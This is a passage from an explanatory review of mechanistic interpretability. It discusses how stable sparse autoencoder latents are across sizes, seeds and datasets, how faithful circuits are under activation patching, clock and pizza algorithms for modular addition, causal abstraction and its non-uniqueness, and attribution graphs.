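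Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the activations of one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. As the SAEs grew, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. To find out where the improvement came from, they moved latents from one SAE to another, which they call stitching. This works because a reconstruction is a sum of contributions from separate latents. If adding a latent from a larger SAE reduces a smaller SAE's error, the latent supplies information the smaller one lacked. If the error grows, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

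There are too many combinations to test, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length 1. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce that dictionary's error when added to it. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest direction in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher where this latent was active than where it wasn't, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. So small dictionaries leave some things out altogether and describe others coarsely.

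Among the latents that did have counterparts, some in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as if they were combinations rather than products of splitting. An SAE would learn these because combining features can lower the loss. Suppose two features have directions at right angles and are both active at 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activation with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. In the earlier example, an SAE with enough room may therefore learn a latent for each of the nine combinations of colour and shape, instead of one for each of the six individual colours and shapes.

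Leask and colleagues looked for combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one large SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into parts for sports, words starting with R, Ireland and sports leagues. The researchers then gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73 per cent of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the second one.

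This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries share parts, but weaker evidence that they are nothing more than those parts, because the second SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. The rest might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A direction with several parts could also do a single job in the network, just as Benzer's cistron is one unit of function although it contains hundreds of nucleotides. Still, no single dictionary size in the experiments gave a list that was both complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

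### Latents with unexpected exceptions

Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described and named, is more troublesome than splitting. A latent for a general feature stops responding to some instances of that feature because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. For example, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of different sizes on a Google embedding model, which converts each text into one list of numbers. In each SAE, they looked for the latent that best detected words starting with "a". The table shows how often that latent responded to four groups of these words.

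| Words starting with | 512 latents | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ah" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "ab" | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| "ap" | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| "as" | 99% | 39% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 latents also had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which pointed partly in the general "a" direction. For a word like "apple", the "ap" latent can therefore represent both the first letter and the first two letters, and leaving the "a" latent off means one fewer active latent. "Starts with a" would be a reasonable label for the "a" latent, since every text that activates it would fit, but the latent can also be inactive on words that start with "a".

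In the largest SAE, the general latent responds to nearly all the words again. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, the dip at intermediate sizes disappeared. This suggests that the missing responses come mainly from allowing too few active latents, and less from too small a dictionary.

### The same data with a different random start

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts with. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different seeds and found that the SAEs learned substantially different features. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

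Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested which latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

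On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of the latents were "stable", meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were "unstable", reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer.

A similarity of 0.7 is much too high to be a coincidence, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in this space would be about 0.15. But two directions with that similarity are about 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Two latents can therefore count as the same and still respond to somewhat different inputs. With a stricter threshold, fewer latents would count as stable.

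Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable latents by switching off some of the stable ones and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents made little difference to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions of the next word, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. In automatically written descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4 per cent of unstable latents and 32 per cent of stable ones. Many unstable latents seem to respond to fragments of spelling, capital letters and punctuation.

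### Different directions in the same subspace

Unstable latents could be noise, or different descriptions of the same thing. Two surveyors could describe positions on a flat field equally well, one using north and east and the other using north-east and north-west. Similarly, if several features lie in a subspace with few dimensions, two SAEs could learn different directions within it and reconstruct the activations equally well.

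Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though different runs found similar subspaces for them.

The pattern is similar in GPT-2. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents nearly as well as for its own. So something about unstable latents is reproducible as a group, even though the individual latents are not.

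However, the subspace that unstable latents share is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, its effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the full 768, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. A subspace with more than 450 dimensions is too large to interpret as a single unit. It may contain many smaller subspaces like the plane in the artificial data, but the experiments have not separated them, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

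### How the training recipe affects agreement

Agreement between seeds also depends on how researchers train the SAEs. In the same layer of GPT-2, SAEs trained with the older penalty on total value had almost no unstable latents, and up to 81 per cent were stable. But the most stable of these SAEs reproduced only 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the main TopK version. Allowing more active latents in TopK SAEs improved the reconstruction but raised the share of unstable latents from 5 per cent with 32 active to 12 per cent with 80. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of the latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

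Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the SAE's weights. They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and a stricter standard that required latents to match in both the encoder and the decoder. The penalty raised the share of live latents that matched across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. It also left most of the dictionary dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 latents still live in one SAE.

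Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a dictionary of a suitable size. They did not train an ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents, which would have shown how much of the improvement is due to size alone. But the penalty did more than remove latents that disagreed, because the number of shared latents also rose, from about 330 (2 per cent of the original 16,384) to about 600 (35 per cent of 1,699).

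### The case for a unique set of features

Peng and colleagues argue that these disagreements are compatible with a single correct set of features, which they call atomic. They start from a postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input x, the network's activation f(x) is

f(x) = A z(x).

The columns of A are the directions of the M atomic features, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present in the input. These values are never negative, and at most K are above zero for any input. The directions must also be arranged so that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. This guarantees that two different lists with at most K active features can't produce the same activation. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet the condition if only one feature is active at a time.

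Given the postulate, one can prove that any dictionary with M entries and at most K features active at a time that reproduces all the activations exactly must be the original dictionary, up to the order of its entries. Exact reproduction sometimes requires at least K active features whatever the dictionary's size, and at least 2K if the dictionary has fewer than M entries.

The theorem's richness condition requires every possible set of K features to occur together in some inputs. The strengths of the features in each set must also vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices could contain all their combinations.

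The example of colours and shapes isn't rich, because each colour and shape is either fully present or absent, and nothing is both red and blue. A dictionary of nine combinations can therefore describe each object with one active latent instead of two, which would be impossible under the theorem if the example were rich. If redness and squareness could each have any strength, one "red square" latent could not represent every combination of strengths, because increasing its value would increase both by the same proportion.

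Language may not be rich in this sense. With 131,072 atomic features and 32 active at a time, there would be about 10¹²⁸ sets, and some look impossible, such as any set that includes poodles but not dogs. Peng and colleagues cover such hierarchies in a separate theorem. Under its conditions, a large enough SAE will still have latents that are active on the right inputs for common general features and their special cases, but the latents' directions may differ from the features' true directions.

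Real SAEs are also too small to hold every feature, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let p be the share of inputs in which a feature is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all the features beyond the m most common. An SAE with m latents that comes close enough to the lowest possible loss will recover every feature for which

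p ≥ C T(m),

where C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger SAEs should recover a growing set of the commonest features. The proof assumes that the SAE has the right number of active latents and that no two features always occur together.

The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional only to the square root of m, so an SAE with four times as many latents is guaranteed to recover only twice as many features. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs do considerably better than this in simulations.

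### Testing the theory

The recovery principle predicts that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts and SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted two latents as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had matches at all five larger sizes. In the larger SAEs, frequently active latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory implies.

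They also repeated the training with a new seed at three sizes, but only for the Google model. The results give the theory some support but show that it leaves much unexplained.

| Latents in the SAE | Matched with a second seed | Matched at every larger size |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

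The number of latents shared by both seeds rises steeply with dictionary size, as the theory predicts. But the number found with only one seed grows proportionally faster, from 532 to 14,912 between the last two rows. Only about half of the extra latents in the larger dictionary are reproducible.

Peng and colleagues explain leftover latents as "molecules", mixtures of atomic features that an SAE uses to save room. For example, one latent in the SAE with 4,096 latents responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometrical transformations. The SAE with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these. If this explanation is right, latents that don't match across SAEs of one size should be replaced by latents that do match across larger SAEs.

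The comparison between seeds stops at 32,768 latents and has only one extra run per size, so this is still an open question for the embedding models. The 30 per cent overlap that Paulo and Belrose found at 131,000 latents may not be evidence against it, because their SAEs were trained on activations inside a language model and may have had the wrong number of active latents for the recovery principle to apply. An embedding model summarises a whole text in one list of numbers, while a language model has a separate activation at each position and uses it to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest language model activations as a natural next test.

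### Different training data

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the features common in both sets. When each SAE had 16,384 latents, between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions matched across pairs of datasets. Peng and colleagues compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions along which data vary the most. At most 15 per cent of the PCA directions matched, and typically only about 1 per cent did.

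Agreement between seeds is weak evidence that a latent belongs to the network. PCA has no random start, so it finds the same directions every time it runs on the same data and would do perfectly on a test of agreement between seeds, even though its directions mostly reflect the particular dataset. In Wimsatt's terms, 96 SAEs with the same data, design and loss are not 96 independent methods. A bias in the loss could produce the same artefact in every run, much as sample preparation produced mesosomes. Agreement across datasets is a harder test, although the SAEs still share a loss.

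Even so, between 41 and 74 per cent of the latents had no match in an SAE trained on other data. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) offer a reason in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They show in a simplified model that the best SAE for a dataset will often merge features that occur together in it.

Suppose an SAE has room for only one latent, which is either on or off, to represent two features of equal size, one for knives and one for forks. In 100 texts, 50 mention both, 20 mention only forks and 10 mention only knives. A latent for forks misses the knives in 60 texts, and a latent for knives misses the forks in 70. A latent for both makes an error of the same size only in the 30 texts that mention one without the other. This merged latent is best whenever the two features appear together more often than either appears alone. On a dataset of soup recipes,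 where forks seldom appear with spoons or knives, the best latent might be different, even for the same network.

In such cases the merged latent minimises the SAE's loss, so better training won't remove it. Mencattini and colleagues prove that, under fixed limits on dictionary size and sparsity, requiring one feature per latent cannot improve the reconstruction and may make it worse. Peng and colleagues recommend relaxing those limits by using a larger dictionary with more active latents.

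### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

A latent that is easy to describe may not reflect anything the network has learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The usual automatic method of describing latents gave plausible explanations for the latents in these SAEs too. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a latent can reliably respond to a particular word or spelling without the network having learned anything about it.

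Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same control with a random version of GPT-2. They call it a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain scan of a dead fish that appeared to show activity. The latents again scored well for interpretability, but the share of stable latents fell sharply, and unstable ones became the majority across a wide range of matching thresholds. So in this test, reproducibility distinguished the trained network from the random one, but interpretability scores did not.

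### The latent, the subspace or the stable subset

A single latent seems to be a well-defined unit when the feature it represents is common and often occurs without the features that usually accompany it. Such latents tend to reappear when the seed, size or data changes, and researchers don't have to choose a special dictionary to find them. For other features, researchers have to look for a different unit.

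One option is to keep only the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several runs, removed duplicates and built new dictionaries from the most reproducible ones. After brief training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. With further training, some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction. Latents that recur may also be hard to interpret. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that the latents with the largest share of the total activation are harder to interpret and more likely to be near-duplicates. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supply about 8 per cent of the activation, and in some SAEs more than 30 per cent.

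The subspace is a better unit when several features share a few dimensions, as the seven weekdays share a plane. Two SAEs could divide that plane differently, and if both reconstructed it equally well, it would be a mistake to ask which had found the real directions. But a subspace is useful only if it is small enough to study and researchers can find it reliably. So far they have mostly found such subspaces for features they could recognise, such as days and months.

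The choice matters most for rare features, which a second SAE is least likely to find again. The stable latents carry most of the information, so they are enough to show what a network usually does. But anyone trying to list every feature and check for dangerous ones needs the rare features too.

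## Circuits

A list of features describes what a network represents, but not how it computes one feature from another. To explain that, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts thought to carry out particular tasks. In language models, these parts are often attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier words in a text to a later one, and the text determines how much it takes from each word. MLP layers, which are ordinary layers of neurons, come between the attention heads and work on one word at a time.

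Researchers test most claims about circuits with activation patching. They run a model on two sentences that differ only in a name, then run it on the first sentence again, replacing one attention head's activation with the one it had on the second. If the model's answer changes to match the second sentence, that head carries information about the name. To test a whole circuit, researchers usually replace the activations of everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task.

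### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of test to explain how the small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the difference between the two names' logits measures how much more probable the model makes one than the other. GPT-2's average difference was 3.56 in favour of the right name, so that name was typically about 35 times as probable as the other.

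The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes 1.1 per cent of the possible head-position pairs. One group of heads detects that "John" has already appeared. A second group passes this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

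To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it is. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 per cent of its original value. The 26 heads aren't enough by themselves, however, because the model also needs the MLP layers after the first to do the task, and the experiment left all the MLP layers unchanged.

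When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then checked for further gaps by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. Removing random sets of heads affected both about equally, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original logit difference. So the circuit leaves out some of the ways GPT-2 finds the indirect object.

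A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. But it did worse than the 26-head circuit when random sets of heads were removed from both the circuit and the model. A close match in output is therefore a poor way to choose between circuits.

### How the score depends on the method

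Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in several other reasonable ways. They replaced the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads, took replacement activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, or made the replacements at every position in the sentence. The score varied widely. When they replaced connections at the positions the circuit specifies, which is the test that best fits the original claim, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did.

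The scores behind the average also varied widely between sentences. In some tests, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit that matches the model on average may do so partly because its errors cancel out.

Miller and colleagues then studied tiny networks built from written programs, so that the right circuit should be known in advance. One network takes a string of characters and outputs the fraction so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Replacing that connection's activations with those from another string therefore changes nothing, but setting them to zero removes the position and the network fails. The connection counts as part of the circuit under the second test but not the first.

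Neither test is wrong, but only one includes keeping track of positions as part of the task. When Miller and colleagues used the first kind of replacement both to define the right circuit and to search for it, three search algorithms all found that circuit. So in these networks, circuits pass the uniqueness test only after someone has fixed the task and the type of replacement, much as two chemists agree on the entropy of mixing only if they use the same variables.

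Even a reliable patching result doesn't show what a part does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden change also disturbs other parts of the brain that depend on the region, so its effect doesn't measure what the region itself contributes. In GPT-2, the effect can instead understate a part's contribution, so someone who switched off the name movers and saw a 5 per cent drop might wrongly conclude that they hardly mattered.

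### Clocks and pizzas

The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, warn that if this were false, each network could have its own procedure for the same task, and efforts to understand language models would almost certainly fail. Researchers can test the hypothesis in detail on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, because the task is simple.

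In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, adds two numbers modulo 113. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then finds the point at the combined angle by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

with a similar formula for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. This amounts to starting at a and turning the hand of a clock by b.

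With a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network used five circles with different values of k, which prevented such near ties. Two numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so the right answer's total score is clearly the highest.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition use a different procedure. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but then take the midpoint of the two numbers being added. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is on the line that joins 3 and 9. So is the midpoint of 1 and 5, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 10, which add up to 18, or 6 on the clock. Every pair with a sum of 6 has its midpoint on this line, and every other sum has its own line. The lines cut the circle into slices, so Zhong and colleagues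 called this procedure the pizza and the earlier one the clock.

The pizza has a weakness, because 12 and 6 also add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. More generally, the pizza gives a possible answer c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The first factor is the distance from the centre to the midpoint, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. If the numbers are 56 apart modulo 113, it is only 0.014 on the circle with k = 1 but almost 1 on the circle with k = 2, so a network with several circles can still find the answer.

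Zhong and colleagues told the procedures apart by checking whether a network's confidence depended on how far apart the two numbers were, as it does in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Small changes in a network's design or its random starting weights could change which procedure it learned. Some networks used more than one at once.

In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that all these networks carry out a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that a number below 15 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split up in this way, but each circle still narrows down the answer. On the circle with k = 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, because 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of the 113 in a full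 turn. That circle therefore gives high scores to a set of numbers about 8 apart, and other circles give high scores to different sets. The right answer is the number that belongs to all of them. In a follow-up, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued that the networks described as clocks and pizzas form equivalent representations and use the same algorithm.

The best choice of unit depends on what we want to generalise about. The abstract algorithm explains why networks with different designs all use several circles and why they need only a few. It doesn't explain why one network's output is less confident for 1 + 57 than for 1 + 2, which depends on how the network combines the two numbers. Temperature is likewise one kind for the laws of heat flow and several for the laws of heat capacity. Hu and colleagues cite similar results for language models, in which the algorithm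 stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. So the universality hypothesis may hold for algorithms even where it fails for particular heads and neurons.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. A causal abstraction is a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the two have matching effects.

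One algorithm for adding three numbers computes an intermediate variable S = a + b, then outputs S + c. Another computes T = b + c, then outputs a + T. Their outputs are always the same, so we can't tell from a network's answers which one it uses.

Now take a network with two hidden neurons. The first has an activation of a + b, the second has an activation of c, and the output is their sum. We map the first neuron to S and test the mapping with two inputs:

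| Input | S = a + b | T = b + c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 9 | 12 | 16 |

If we run the first algorithm on 1, 2, 3 but set S to its value from the other input, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If we run the network on 1, 2, 3 and copy in the first neuron's activation from the other input, the output is also 12. This is called an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the network's output. If we instead set T to its value from the other input, the second algorithm predicts 1 + 12 = 13. No mapping to T can make the network match the second algorithm's predictions for every pair of inputs, because the first neuron has already combined a and b.

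An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its final state into the algorithm's variables. In the second, we translate the intervention into one on the algorithm, then run the algorithm. This is the closure test with interventions added. Researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions for which the outputs agree.

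A variable can correspond to several neurons. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network checks whether two inputs, x and y, are equal. One neuron computes x − y and another computes y − x, and both replace negative results with zero. If the inputs are equal, both activations are zero; otherwise, one is positive. The variable "equal" therefore maps to the pair of neurons and is true when their activations match.

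### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether such tests leave only one explanation. They chose networks small enough to check every possibility. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

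Méloux and colleagues tested every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So the network fails the uniqueness test for both the algorithm and its location.

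As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single unneeded connection. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove some of the duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not narrow the circuits to one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Language models have to do a great many things with the same neurons, so there is some reason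 to hope that they have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the mapping between an algorithm and a network can be. They proved that without a limit, and under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that does the task.

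The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from the activations, work out what value the algorithm's variable should have, and treat that value as if it were stored in the network. The proof also assumes that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, so the mapping can always find a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires. In effect, the mapping runs the algorithm itself. (The network that adds three numbers escapes the theorem because its hidden neurons have the same activations for 1, 2, 3 as for 2, 1, 3.)

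Hilary Putnam raised this problem for physical objects in 1988. He argued that any object, such as a rock, carries out every finite computation if we can pair its states with the computation's states however we like. David Chalmers replied that the object must also have separate parts that affect one another in the same way as the parts of the computation do. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's condition precise, but the theorem shows that the condition isn't enough if any function of the activations can count as a part.

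Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on the indirect-object task, using Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The algorithm's only intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm reached perfect interchange accuracy on models with random weights. It also matched trained models that were too small to learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network can do the task, so the problem is wider in practice than the theorem shows.

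In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to judge whether the inputs were equal in both pairs or in neither. When the mapping could only rotate or reflect the activations, the algorithm matched the early layers much better than the third, which suggested where the network did the computation. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly, so the match no longer showed where the computation happened. An algorithm that copied the first input to its intermediate variable stayed at around 50 per cent accuracy even with a flexible mapping, probably because the mapping was still not complex enough.

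### Limiting the mappings

The obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. This restriction fits the linear representation hypothesis, and Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of such mappings rose during training roughly as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task. But the restriction makes the result depend on an assumption about how networks store information. A model that used the algorithm but represented something in a more complicated way would fail the test.

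Rotations can also find variables that a network doesn't use, as *Parasite Features* (2026) shows. In its example, a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The subject's gender should not affect whether the verb is singular or plural. The example then adds a neuron that happens to record gender but that the rest of the model ignores. Patching along the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for number transfers some of the difference in gender to the direction for number, so gender appears to control the verb.

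The same thing can happen in a network that adds three numbers. Suppose its first neuron computes a + b + c in one step and sends it to the output, while its second neuron computes a + b − c and has no effect on anything. Half the sum of the two activations is a + b, and half the difference is c. If we exchange the half-sum between our two inputs and keep the half-difference, the activations become 12 and 6, and the output is 12. The network passes the test for S with every pair of inputs, although it never uses a + b as an intermediate step.

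A second reply is to require that mappings generalise. Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping for the indirect-object task on names it hadn't been trained on, and its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training names. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. The requirement is a good one, because an explanation that works only for the examples used to find it explains very little. However, it would not exclude the mapping with the idle neuron, which works for all numbers. To exclude that mapping, we also have to check that each neuron in it makes a difference when the network runs normally.

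*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching outputs also does not determine where a variable is located in the network. A network and an algorithm can agree under every intervention even when the network has no separate group of neurons for each variable. Researchers have to impose this separation by dividing the neurons into groups and allowing each variable to depend on only one group.

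### Accepting several descriptions

The third reply is that more than one explanation can be correct. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The definitions in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also allow several alignments between the same network and the same simpler model.

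Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) disagree in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a network's own computations form a unique explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers should try to extract it. They call an explanation faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network and its steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This rules out many of the 85 XOR circuits, if those circuits compute the right answers differently from the full network. But people still have to decide which activations count as a step in the explanation, and all 159 mappings passed a test of the network's internal states.

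Whether several explanations are acceptable seems to depend on what they are for. If two circuits both show how to change a model's answer, we can use either. But one circuit may not be enough to show that a model has no other way of producing a dangerous output. The backup name movers did almost nothing until the main ones were removed, so a circuit that perfectly explains a model's normal behaviour could still miss them.

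### Attribution graphs

Most of these studies covered one narrow task. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps behind a language model's response to almost any short prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the final answer.

The method traces a replacement model, which is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for a cross-layer transcoder. The researchers trained the transcoder to stand in for these layers because their neurons are hard to interpret. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the same activations. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all the later ones.

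In tests on a small model, the replacement chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms equal to the difference between the original layers' outputs and the transcoder's predictions. If a layer's true output is 10 and the latents supply 8, the error term is 2. The researchers also copy the attention heads' weightings from the original model. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and every link in the graph is a simple multiplication.

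One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas latents in the original model with that of latents for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The latents in the graph are units of the replacement model. The matching output is not evidence that the original model has the same units, because the error terms guarantee a match however good or bad the latents are. The graph also doesn't explain where the error terms come from. Another transcoder might divide the same computation differently, just as SAEs trained from different random starts find partly different latents. Cross-layer latents can also skip steps, so the graph may show a single direct link where the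 original model passes a signal through several MLP layers in turn.

Interventions connect the graph to the original model. The experiment with California is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital, and that this representation affects the answer. It is much weaker evidence that the model has the particular Texas latents in the graph, because a different set of latents covering the same directions could have passed the test. The graph can also show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the attention heads selected it, because the attention weightings are copied.

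## Components of a network's weights

A network's weights are part of the network itself, unlike the latents in an attribution graph, so units defined on the weights could describe everything the network does. But different weights can compute the same function.

### Different weights, same function

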